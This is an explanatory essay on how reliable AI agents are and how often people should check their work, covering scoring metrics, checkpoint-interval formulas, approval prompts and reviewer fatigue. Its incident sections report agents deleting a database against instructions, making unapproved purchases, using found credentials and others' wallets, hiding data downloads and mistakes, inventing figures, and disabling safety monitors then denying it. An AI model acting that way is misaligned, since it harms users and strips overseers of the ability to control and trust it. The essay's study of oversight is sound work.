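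The Brier score, by contrast, rises with accuracy. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If an agent always claims to be 100% certain, the gap is 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its Brier score equals its accuracy. Such an agent could raise its score by succeeding more often, without getting any better at recognizing its own mistakes. This matters for the headline result because the dashboard's overall predictability score equals the Brier score for all 15 agents, and predictability makes up a third of overall reliability.

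Robustness scores become less informative as accuracy rises. They divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy. If rewording cuts accuracy from 99% to 98%, the score is still about 0.99, although the agent fails twice as often.

Discrimination is the best measure for answering the objection because it compares an agent's successes with its failures, so completing more tasks doesn't raise the score by itself. It is also one of the measures that improved least, which is fairly good evidence that agents can become much more accurate without becoming much better at recognizing their own failures.

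How far reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on the measure. Between the two groups in the table, accuracy rises by 44 percentage points and overall reliability by only 12, from 0.73 to 0.85. But reliability started much closer to its maximum. The share of failed tasks falls by a factor of 2.9, and the distance from perfect reliability falls by a factor of 1.8. By this second measure, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller.

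In *New Paper*, their essay on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. They expect progress to be slower than a straight-line extension of the trend, which would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years, because they think that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also consider whether people could tolerate unpredictable failures once these become rare. For autonomous work where mistakes have serious consequences, they think this would take an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They can't test either prediction with their data.

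### Do errors become less consistent?

If the programmer runs her agent ten times on the double-charging bug, its error is consistent if it wrongly blames the customer's browser every time, and inconsistent if it blames the browser in some runs and the database or the bank in others. She can discover an inconsistent error by running the agent twice and comparing the answers, but a consistent error would produce the same wrong answer each time, which would look like confirmation.

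Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the balance between these two kinds of error changes. They used a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. The researchers divide variance by total error and call the result *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

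Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. On every kind of task, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

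Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore also split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were substantially less consistent. They found the same pattern in programming tasks when they split attempts by number of actions.

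When the researchers instructed models to reason for longer, accuracy rose, and errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4. So the link between longer reasoning and erratic answers doesn't show that the reasoning causes them. More likely, a model writes more when it is uncertain, and that uncertainty also makes its answers vary.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones on both easy and hard questions, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or declined, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner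 than they learned to follow it steadily.

Error-incoherence can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. Suppose a model's bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Total error falls by three-quarters and variance by half, but error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

On the programming tasks, error-incoherence can rise simply because a model succeeds more often. The researchers score each unit test as passed or failed. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it equals *p*. It is 0 for a model that never passes the test and 90% for one that passes 90% of the time. Something similar may have happened on the hardest general-knowledge questions, where a small model is often wrong in the same way and a larger one is sometimes right.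 This effect can't easily explain the result for longer and shorter attempts at the same task, since those were about equally accurate.

Repetition can reduce inconsistent errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so the average of four answers had a quarter of the variance of a single answer. Bias didn't change, so averaging, like the voting in MAKER, doesn't correct errors that a model makes consistently. Repetition is also less practical for an agent that acts on the world, because it can't, for example, take back a refund and try again.

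Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They qualify this conclusion because their tasks had clear correct answers and they believe the models' training rewarded roughly the right things. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable and other errors shrink.

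### How harm can grow while errors fall

In a simple count of errors, a misnamed folder counts as much as a deleted database. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A few months earlier, a journalist had asked OpenAI's Operator agent to look for cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without his approval. Each agent took one unauthorized action, but the deletion did far more damage than the purchase.

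Rabanser and colleagues measure how often agents break rules separately from how serious the violations are. In the dashboard scores, the five most accurate agents broke rules in about 3% of tasks, compared with 15% for the five least accurate. The average severity of a violation differed little between the groups. On a scale where a minor violation counts 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1, it was 0.39 for the most accurate agents and 0.46 for the least accurate. Without one agent that had very few violations, the average is 0.46 in both groups. These averages are rough, since the most accurate agents committed few violations and a language model judged them all. But they suggest that agents have become better at following rules, while the violations they still commit are about as serious as before.

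The harm a user should expect also depends on how much work the agent does:

expected harm = errors per step × average harm per error × number of steps.

People who see an agent make fewer mistakes may give it more work and wider access, which raises the number of steps it takes and the cost of each error. Suppose a programmer's old agent makes an error that nobody repairs in 1% of its steps. It takes 2,000 steps a month on code she reviews, and each error costs her $5 in time. A new agent makes a tenth as many errors per step.

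| Agent and job | Steps a month | Errors a month | Cost of errors | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, reviewed code | 2,000 | 20 | $5 each | $100 |
| New agent, same job | 2,000 | 2 | $5 each | $10 |
| New agent, five times the work | 10,000 | 10 | $5 each | $50 |
| New agent, five times the work and access to payments | 10,000 | 10 | Nine at $5, one at $500 | $545 |

If she changes nothing else, her losses fall tenfold. If she gives the new agent five times as much work, they still fall by half. But if she also lets it change live payment records, and one error in ten then costs $500 while the rest still cost $5, her losses rise more than fivefold. The average cost of an error rises from $5 to $54.50, which alone cancels the tenfold improvement.

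She may still think this a good bargain, since the new agent does five times as much work and the loss per step is still about five cents. But almost all of her losses now come from one kind of rare error, which makes them harder to anticipate. If serious errors occur independently and once a month on average, about 37% of months will have none. After a first month without one, she might easily give the agent more access.

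An agent that does more work also takes more irreversible actions. At the 0.8% rate from Anthropic's usage study, the old agent would take 16 a month and the new one 80. Requiring her approval before each one would limit the damage even if the error rate stayed the same.

Human review before the work takes effect therefore matters as much as the error rate. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person catches its failures, but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. The longer an agent runs between human checks, the closer it comes to being an autonomous system.

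### When agents exceed their permissions

Some of the most serious errors of 2026 were actions that agents had no permission to take. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began to report such behaviour more systematically. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes six more cases that OpenAI disclosed in September. In one, a model was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. It used an exposed access key without authorization, still failed to get the figures, and invented them. In another, an unreleased model had found the right answer to a question about large lakes but had been told to cite a web source. It uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without asking the user.

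These agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given, but by means nobody had approved. More capable agents won't necessarily do this less often. An agent that doesn't know how to use an access key fails to answer the question, while a more capable one has more ways around an obstacle, including some it shouldn't use. This resembles the consistent errors that Hägele and colleagues expect where training rewards the wrong thing. If training rewards a correct answer regardless of how the agent got it, the agent may learn to ignore limits that get in the way.

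The cases differ greatly in severity. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* compares three that involved US government websites during training and evaluation. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agents reached only public information. At the Census Bureau, they used credentials they had found online to obtain data that was already public. In the third case, an agent that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to break into a Department of Education site. All three would count as incidents, though none is known to have exposed private government data.

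Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four worse cases from June, two of which OpenAI rated critical. In one of the critical cases, a model that had been looking for public information entered an organization's internal system, changed it, and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It didn't tell its evaluators. In a less serious case, a model used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something its task required. Its notes show that it had considered whether it had permission and decided it could go ahead because the wallet's details were public.

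OpenAI discovered three of these four cases only in August or September. Late discovery adds to the harm, since an agent with access to a system can keep using it until someone notices. The delays also show that reviewing a result can miss how the agent obtained it. In the second critical case, a model downloaded hospital data after the site had blocked its request. Another model graded the work, marked some of the answers correct, and did not consistently report the unauthorized access.

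Some agents also interfered with the information that human checks rely on. During a long run, an agent may summarize its work so that it can continue once its context is full. IT-Online reports that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote instructions into these summaries to hide mistakes from the user. One instruction was to invent missing historical data without saying so. Someone who checked only the final report could miss both the original error and the decision to conceal it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that, in October, two agents on internal coding jobs switched off or removed safety monitoring, and one then denied it.

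These reports can't show whether such behaviour is becoming more common. OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, but calculating a rate also requires the number of runs without an incident. Most of the 19 happened in May or June, and OpenAI identified or published them months later. A company that looks harder for violations will find more of them even if its agents have improved.

The best evidence of improvement is still the fall in violations that Rabanser and colleagues measured. They found that each developer's most capable model broke the fewest rules. The remaining violations on τ-bench were mostly incorrect charges and refunds. But τ-bench is a closed simulation, with a small set of tools and rules that the researchers wrote in advance. Many of the agents in OpenAI's reports could reach the open internet, where they found keys, credentials and wallets that no one had thought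 to forbid. The τ-bench scores may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same models would exceed their permissions on the open internet.

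## How should a limit on steps before a human check be set?

The right limit depends on what the check is for. Suppose an agent makes a lasting error at 1% of its steps. If its user wants at most a 5% chance of finding an error when she checks, the agent can run for about 5 steps. If she wants to lose as little work as possible, it can run for about 45 steps. If one wrong action could do permanent harm, she has to approve that action beforehand, however few steps the agent has taken.

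The *safe interval* is the longest an agent can run between human checks while the risk or expected loss from unchecked errors stays within a stated bound. In the calculations below, *h* is the chance at each step of a lasting error, one that the agent doesn't repair by itself. For now, we assume that *h* is constant and that the person checking notices every error.

### Keeping the risk below a fixed level

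Let α be the largest chance of an error that the user will accept in one uninterrupted run. The required success rate is then 1 − α, and the run-length formula that Sinha and colleagues used gives

*n* = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − *h*).

For an α of 5%, the limit is about 5 steps when *h* is 1% and 51 steps when *h* is 0.1%. When α and *h* are both small, *n* is close to α/*h*, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can run about ten times as long.

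The bound applies to each run between checks, not to the whole job. If the programmer checks the sixty-step payment fix every five steps, the chance of at least one error across all sixty steps is still 45%.

She also needs to know *h*, and a few good runs aren't enough to estimate it. If an agent completes *N* steps without a lasting error, she can be 95% confident only that *h* is below about 3/*N*. To justify a limit of 51 steps, she would need a record of about 3,000 well-checked steps on similar work without a lasting error. She can't use published time horizons instead, because a 99% horizon depends mostly on which curve someone fitted. And if the agent errs at 2% of steps on hard jobs and never on easy ones, a five-step limit based on the 1% average carries a 10% risk on every hard job.

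### Wasting as little work as possible

A five-step limit is often impractical. If each check costs as much as ten of the agent's steps, checking every five steps triples the cost of the job. For work that is easy to redo, it makes more sense to choose the interval with the lowest total cost.

Let *C* be the cost of one check, measured in steps' worth of work. Checking every *n* steps adds *C*/*n* to the cost of each step. An error is about equally likely to occur anywhere in the interval, so on average half the interval's work comes after it and has to be redone. Errors therefore add *h* × *n*/2 per step. The total is

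*C*/*n* + *hn*/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

*n* = √(2*C*/*h*).

Engineers have long used this rule to decide how often a computer should save its work in case it crashes. Young derived it in 1974 in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. His example was an IBM machine whose jobs failed about once every 14.7 hours and took 15 seconds to save, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) worked out when the approximation holds. If a save takes five minutes and the machine fails once a day, Young's rule gives 120 minutes and Daly's more accurate formula gives 117. If the machine fails every 15 minutes, Young's rule gives 12 minutes and Daly's gives 9, because failures are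 so frequent that most happen in the first half of an interval.

Rough estimates of *C* and *h* are enough, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the combined loss from checks and errors by only 25%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives an example from language-model training on 504 graphics processors. In one phase, the operators waited 1.4 times the ideal interval between saves and lost 1.82% of their time, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.72%.

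The table compares the two aims for an agent whose checks cost ten steps each.

| Error rate per step | Limit for a 5% risk | Least-cost interval | Chance of an error within the least-cost interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 steps | 45 steps | 36% |
| 0.1% | 51 steps | 141 steps | 13% |
| 0.01% | 512 steps | 447 steps | 4% |

When errors become ten times rarer, a user who wants to minimize cost should make the interval between checks only about three times longer, because each remaining error spoils more work in a longer interval.

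At an error rate of 1%, the interval that minimizes checking and rework combined leaves her with more than a one-in-three chance of finding something wrong at each check. She may accept that for a draft report but not for payment code. At 0.01%, that interval is 447 steps, which is shorter than the 5% limit allows. Errors are unlikely at that rate, but she would still check that often because one error could spoil so much work.

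### How well the square-root rule fits agents

Young assumed that the operator notices a failure as soon as it happens. That is reasonable for a computer that crashes, but an agent that misreads a log keeps working, and its user learns of the mistake only at the next check. If she can find the bad step and keep everything before it, each error still wastes *n*/2 steps on average, as in Young's calculation. If she has to discard the whole interval, each error wastes *n* steps.

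Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out this second case for language-model agents. The best interval is then roughly √(*C*/*h*), without the 2. Their exact formula is

*n* = ½(√(*C*² + 4*C*/β) − *C*), where β = −ln(1 − *h*).

If a check takes as long as ten steps, the best interval between checks is 27 steps at an error rate of 1% and 95 at 0.1%. However long checks take, the best interval never exceeds 1/β steps, where β is the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, that limit is about 100 steps. With longer intervals, so few are free of errors that the agent spends most of its time redoing them.

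Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 sums on very large numbers. The model got about 5% of steps wrong, and only about half of the chains were correct without checks. A program then checked each stretch of work, and the model redid any stretch that contained an error. The formula correctly predicted which of the tested intervals would be cheapest at each of three prices for a check: 4 steps when a check cost as much as one call to the model, 8 steps at four calls, and 16 steps at sixteen calls.

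This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but the conditions favoured it. The checking program never made a mistake, and every wrong answer was clearly wrong. Even then, the chance of an error varied sharply between steps, so a single *h* was only an average.

It also takes a person time to find the error. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When a result looked wrong, people typically read the record from the start until they reached the first bad step. They then told the agent what to change and waited while it redid the rest.

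Finding an error by reading forward through the agent's steps takes more work when checks are further apart. If inspecting one step takes as much work as *v* of the agent's steps, and checks are *n* steps apart, each error wastes on average *n*/2 steps of redone work and the equivalent of another *vn*/2 steps in reading. The best interval is then √(2*C*/(*h*(1 + *v*))). With an error rate *h* of 1% per step and checks that each take as much work as ten steps (*C* = 10), raising *v* from 0 to 3 halves the best interval from 45 steps to 22.

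Zhou and colleagues built a scheduler along these lines, which chooses checks to minimize the user's expected time. Each step can have its own chance of success, so the scheduler can check often around unreliable steps and skip checks on reliable ones. In a study with 48 people, these intermediate checks cut the time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the agents were simulations with planned mistakes, and a single check at the end is a weak baseline. The study doesn't show whether the scheduler does better than checking every ten steps.

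### Actions that a later check cannot undo

Both calculations assume that the user can fix any error she finds. If the agent has sent a customer's records to the wrong address, she can't undo that whether she checks five steps later or fifty. If an agent takes a harmful, irreversible action at one step in 10,000, a month of 10,000 steps will contain one such action on average, whether its user checks every five steps or every five hundred. More frequent checks can only stop the agent from repeating the action.

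For these actions, approval has to come first. Asking for it is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *a*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* the loss if she doesn't, and *a* the cost of asking. If 1% of refunds are wrong, she catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each one costs the shop $500, an approval saves $4 on average. That easily justifies a minute of her time. If only 0.1% are wrong, it saves 40 cents and may not. But deleting a database worth $100,000 justifies a request even if the agent is wrong only once in 10,000 times, since the approval still saves $8.

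Requiring approval only for irreversible actions need not interrupt users constantly. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the rate in Anthropic's usage study, a user would see one request every 125 actions on average.

Developers sometimes call agents recoverable because software can restore them after a crash. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes how the software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. If the process crashes, the program runs again, skips the recorded steps, and rebuilds its state from the stored results. The paper's example is an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the delivery.

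Restoring this agent to its state before the order would erase its record of the order without cancelling it. The supplier would still ship the parts and send an invoice, and the restored agent might order them again. The same can happen if the process crashes after the supplier accepts the order but before the software records it. To undo an outside effect, someone has to take a new action, such as asking the supplier to cancel, and the supplier can refuse. This is why, in Prakash's example, the manager approves the order before the agent places it.

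Approving actions one at a time still misses harm that no single action causes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines cases in which each step is allowed but the steps together do something the user has forbidden. For example, an agent may have permission to export a customer list and to email files to a contractor, though its user would never let it send the contractor that list. The paper recommends that an approval request restate what the user originally wanted and show what the action would complete when combined with the earlier steps.

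### What agent software offers

Most agent toolkits offer turn limits, which suit the first two aims but not the third. Permission prompts instead stop the agent based on what it is about to do. At the time Anthropic introduced automatic approval in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its coding agent still asked by default before every file edit and shell command. The company acknowledged that this prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. The agent also asked about many actions that users could easily have reversed.

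Automatic approval replaces most of these prompts with a program that judges each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of review. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without one, because the user can review and reverse them later. Everything else goes to a second language model, which first makes a quick decision and reasons at length only if that decision is to block. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action.

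If the second model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is available, it ends the run.

In Anthropic's tests, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that automatic approval shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automatic approval for all his own coding but reviews by hand when Claude comments on other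 teams' work.

An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question or to show its user a plan before it starts. These stops are a small burden when they come at the right moment. But they depend on the agent recognizing that it might be wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents have improved much less at this than at completing tasks.

### Fixed limits or triggered checks

With a fixed interval, every run is checked equally often, although some need far more attention than others. *Cadence* (2026) tested this by having a language model, rather than a person, inspect a coding agent's work and give it advice every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. In runs that were in trouble, the agent solved 24% of problems when inspected every 3 steps and 14% when inspected every 15. In runs that were going well, it solved at least 88% at every interval, so frequent inspection only added work.

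Checking only the runs in trouble would make sense if someone could identify them in time. The developers of several monitoring systems say their systems can do this, and report AUROC scores of 0.85 to 0.94, where guessing again scores 0.5. AUROC measures discrimination, as Rabanser and colleagues did, but here it is applied to a monitor's risk ratings.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores mostly reflect how hard the tasks are. In one example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A monitor that ignores the runs and labels every attempt at the harder task as risky scores 0.90 across all twenty runs. But it gives all ten attempts at a task the same label, so it can't predict which of them will fail. In the large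 collections of runs that the researchers analysed, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind a typical score were between different tasks or different agents.

The researchers then compared only runs of the same task by the same agent. Early in a run, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Scores improved later for weak agents, reaching 0.65 after 20 steps for a group of Llama 3 models. For a much stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, they stayed at about 0.50 throughout the first 20 steps. Across 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict in more capable models, with scores of 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. This weakens the case for relying on monitoring to make longer runs safe, because failures are hardest to predict in the agents that people most want to leave unattended.

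Using recorded runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also calculated that a monitor would need a score of about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, before stopping suspicious runs at step five helped. When they added a fixed cap on steps to a policy that already directed effort towards the more solvable tasks, the agent solved fewer tasks for the same computing budget.

These thresholds are probably too strict for human checks. The researchers assumed that a stopped run was lost, so each false alarm could throw away good work. A person who checks a healthy run can let it continue, so a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking. But a monitor that scores 0.50 is no better than choosing moments at random, however quick the checks are.

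Difficulty, however, is fairly predictable before the agent starts. One method scored 0.84 on new programming tasks using only information about the task. A user can therefore set a different interval for each kind of job. If a check takes as much work as ten steps, the most efficient interval is 141 steps for routine jobs on which the agent errs on 0.1% of steps, and 32 steps for harder jobs on which it errs on 2%.

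Checks triggered by events don't require any prediction. The software can call a person when the agent tries to move money, when it leaves the project folder, or when the same test has failed five times. Calling someone at the first sign of any error would be wasteful, since Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired about half of their errors themselves, often within a few steps. Event triggers miss errors that produce no visible event, so a turn limit is still useful as a backstop.

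### When the reviewer misses errors

Real reviewers miss some errors. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, even though their only task was to supervise. In three of those trials, they saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the step that caused it.

Let *d* be the chance that a check catches an error that is present. If the reviewer misses it, the agent builds on bad work until the next check, when she has another chance. Catching an error takes 1/*d* checks on average, so each error wastes *n*(1/*d* − ½) steps instead of *n*/2. The least-cost interval becomes

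*n* = √(*C* / (*h*(1/*d* − ½))).

| Chance that a check catches an error | Interval at a 1% error rate | Interval at a 0.1% error rate | Steps wasted per error at a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 141 | 22 |
| 80% | 37 | 115 | 27 |
| 50% | 26 | 82 | 39 |
| 13.6% | 12 | 38 | 83 |

By this calculation, a reviewer who misses more errors should check more often. The last row uses a detection rate that Anthropic measured, described below.

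The fixed-risk limit changes too. Suppose the programmer checks each stretch of work once and then accepts it for good. The chance that it contains an error and she misses it is (1 − *d*)(1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ). To keep this below α, the limit is

*n* = ln(1 − α/(1 − *d*)) / ln(1 − *h*).

At an error rate of 1% and an α of 5%, she can let the agent run for 28 steps if she catches 80% of errors, but only 10 if she catches half. Both limits are longer than the original five steps because she is now limiting only the errors she misses.

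Checking more often reduces the total number of errors that get past the reviewer only if it helps her catch a larger share of them, for example because twenty lines of changes are easier to read than two thousand. If the agent makes about ten errors in 1,000 steps and she catches half, about five remain, whether she checks every 10 steps or every 50.

The least-cost formula also assumes that each check is a fresh chance to notice the error. If the programmer believed the agent's explanation about the browser at step 20, she will probably believe it at step 40. A second reviewer may do better, but the two checks are not independent if both people trust the same misleading summary. Zhao and colleagues show that each independent check multiplies the odds that accepted work is wrong by the chance of accepting wrong work divided by the chance of accepting correct work. If each reviewer accepts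 30% of wrong work and 95% of correct work, one check cuts the odds to about a third of their original value, and two independent checks cut them to about a tenth.

### Why more prompts can mean less checking

The formulas use a fixed *d*, but people pay less attention as requests pile up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of requests were harmless.

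A better test is to show people a request that they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic system blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had allowed.

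The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also sells the product that the study favours and was about to make it the default. Even if real users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

People seem to pay more attention when a request is rarer and more substantial. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but users could not reject so many plans without reading them.

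Asking a reviewer about more actions can make an agent less safe if her attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this by comparing a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. Suppose a day's 500 actions include one dangerous command, and the reviewer catches such commands at the rates Anthropic gives, 17% in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If she sees all 500 actions, she has about a 6% chance of stopping the command. If software shows her only the ten actions it ranks as riskiest, and the dangerous command is among them nine times in ten, her chance rises to 15%. This is still poor, and it depends on the software ranking actions well.

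Users also switch prompts off when they receive too many. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge, as when it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. A very short limit may therefore leave an agent with less supervision than a longer one that its user is willing to keep.

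A user who repeatedly approves the same kind of action may not want it approved automatically in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and recommends that prompts show whether an action can be reversed.

Letting people write their own rules doesn't solve the problem if most of the rules require the agent to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with rules for different kinds of consequence. Participants could choose always to allow an action, never to allow it, or to be asked when it came up, and they chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules. Agents then carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. Never allowing actions that exposed private data would have blocked every unwanted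 action of that kind in the study without blocking any that the task required.

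## How would fewer checks change the way people work?

With fewer checks, people would spend less time approving an agent's actions and more time judging finished work. Someone who no longer approves each command can run several agents at once, but a person or a program still has to decide whether the results are good. At one software company that adopted coding agents heavily, human review has already fallen behind.

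### How long agents run now

Most uninterrupted runs are very short. In its usage study of February 2026, Anthropic found that the median run of its coding agent, Claude Code, stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. Only the longest runs grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests may be because many new users joined and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

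Jellyfish Research, which uses data from companies, later found that the median run lasted one minute, the 99th percentile 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile 94 minutes. The companies' staff may work differently from Anthropic's users as a whole, so the difference between Anthropic's 45 minutes and Jellyfish's 94 doesn't measure growth. Some of the longest runs also contained little work. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another only checked on something every ten minutes.

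Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counted actions instead of minutes, in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. The sixty-step search for the payment bug is therefore unusually long. But the study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity, and it could include many of the longest runs.

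### Could agents already run for longer?

Anthropic concluded in February that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One reason is that the longest runs grew smoothly across several model releases. If capability alone determined run length, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic also points to its own staff, who intervened less while the agent succeeded more often, and to METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human nearly five hours.

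The smooth growth suggests that users' habits matter as well as the model, although people also move to a new model gradually, which would smooth out a jump. The growth doesn't show that longer runs would have gone well. Jellyfish's data look less smooth. With Opus 4.7, the 99.9th percentile rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90, within Opus 4.6's earlier range of 70 to 100 minutes.

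METR's estimate is weaker support than it seems because it is for a 50% success rate, and few people would leave important work unattended at those odds. Even under the constant-hazard curve, the most generous of the three compared earlier, a model with a five-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks that take a person about four minutes or less. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would also do three and a half hours of human work in 42 minutes, so a run of that length may already use most of the model's five-hour horizon.

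Many short runs leave no autonomy unused because the agent has finished the job, as when a user asks for a small change and the agent makes it in 45 seconds. The overhang is plausible for code that tests can check thoroughly, but usage data can't establish it, because they show how long people left agents alone, not what would have happened if people had waited longer. A better test would randomly assign longer and shorter intervals between checks to similar jobs, then count the faults people found in the work over the following weeks.

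### From approving actions to supervising agents

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

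This is probably right but incomplete, because people who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of beginners. They may have trusted the agent more from the start or give it harder jobs that need more correction. Interruptions also don't always mean that someone has caught an error. In about a third of them, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

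People seem to be less involved in harder work. In a separate sample from Anthropic's developer platform, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The agent partly makes up for the lower human involvement by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

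In the June study, people made on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user kept control of the details, and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning.

People who knew the subject well also got more work from each prompt. Experts' sessions averaged 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. Most of this gap comes from differences in the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model. After Anthropic controlled for these, each step up a five-point scale of expertise came with 9% more actions per prompt, or about 41% more from bottom to top.

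Expertise seems to help most when something goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. However, Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some users may have been rated more expert because their sessions went well.

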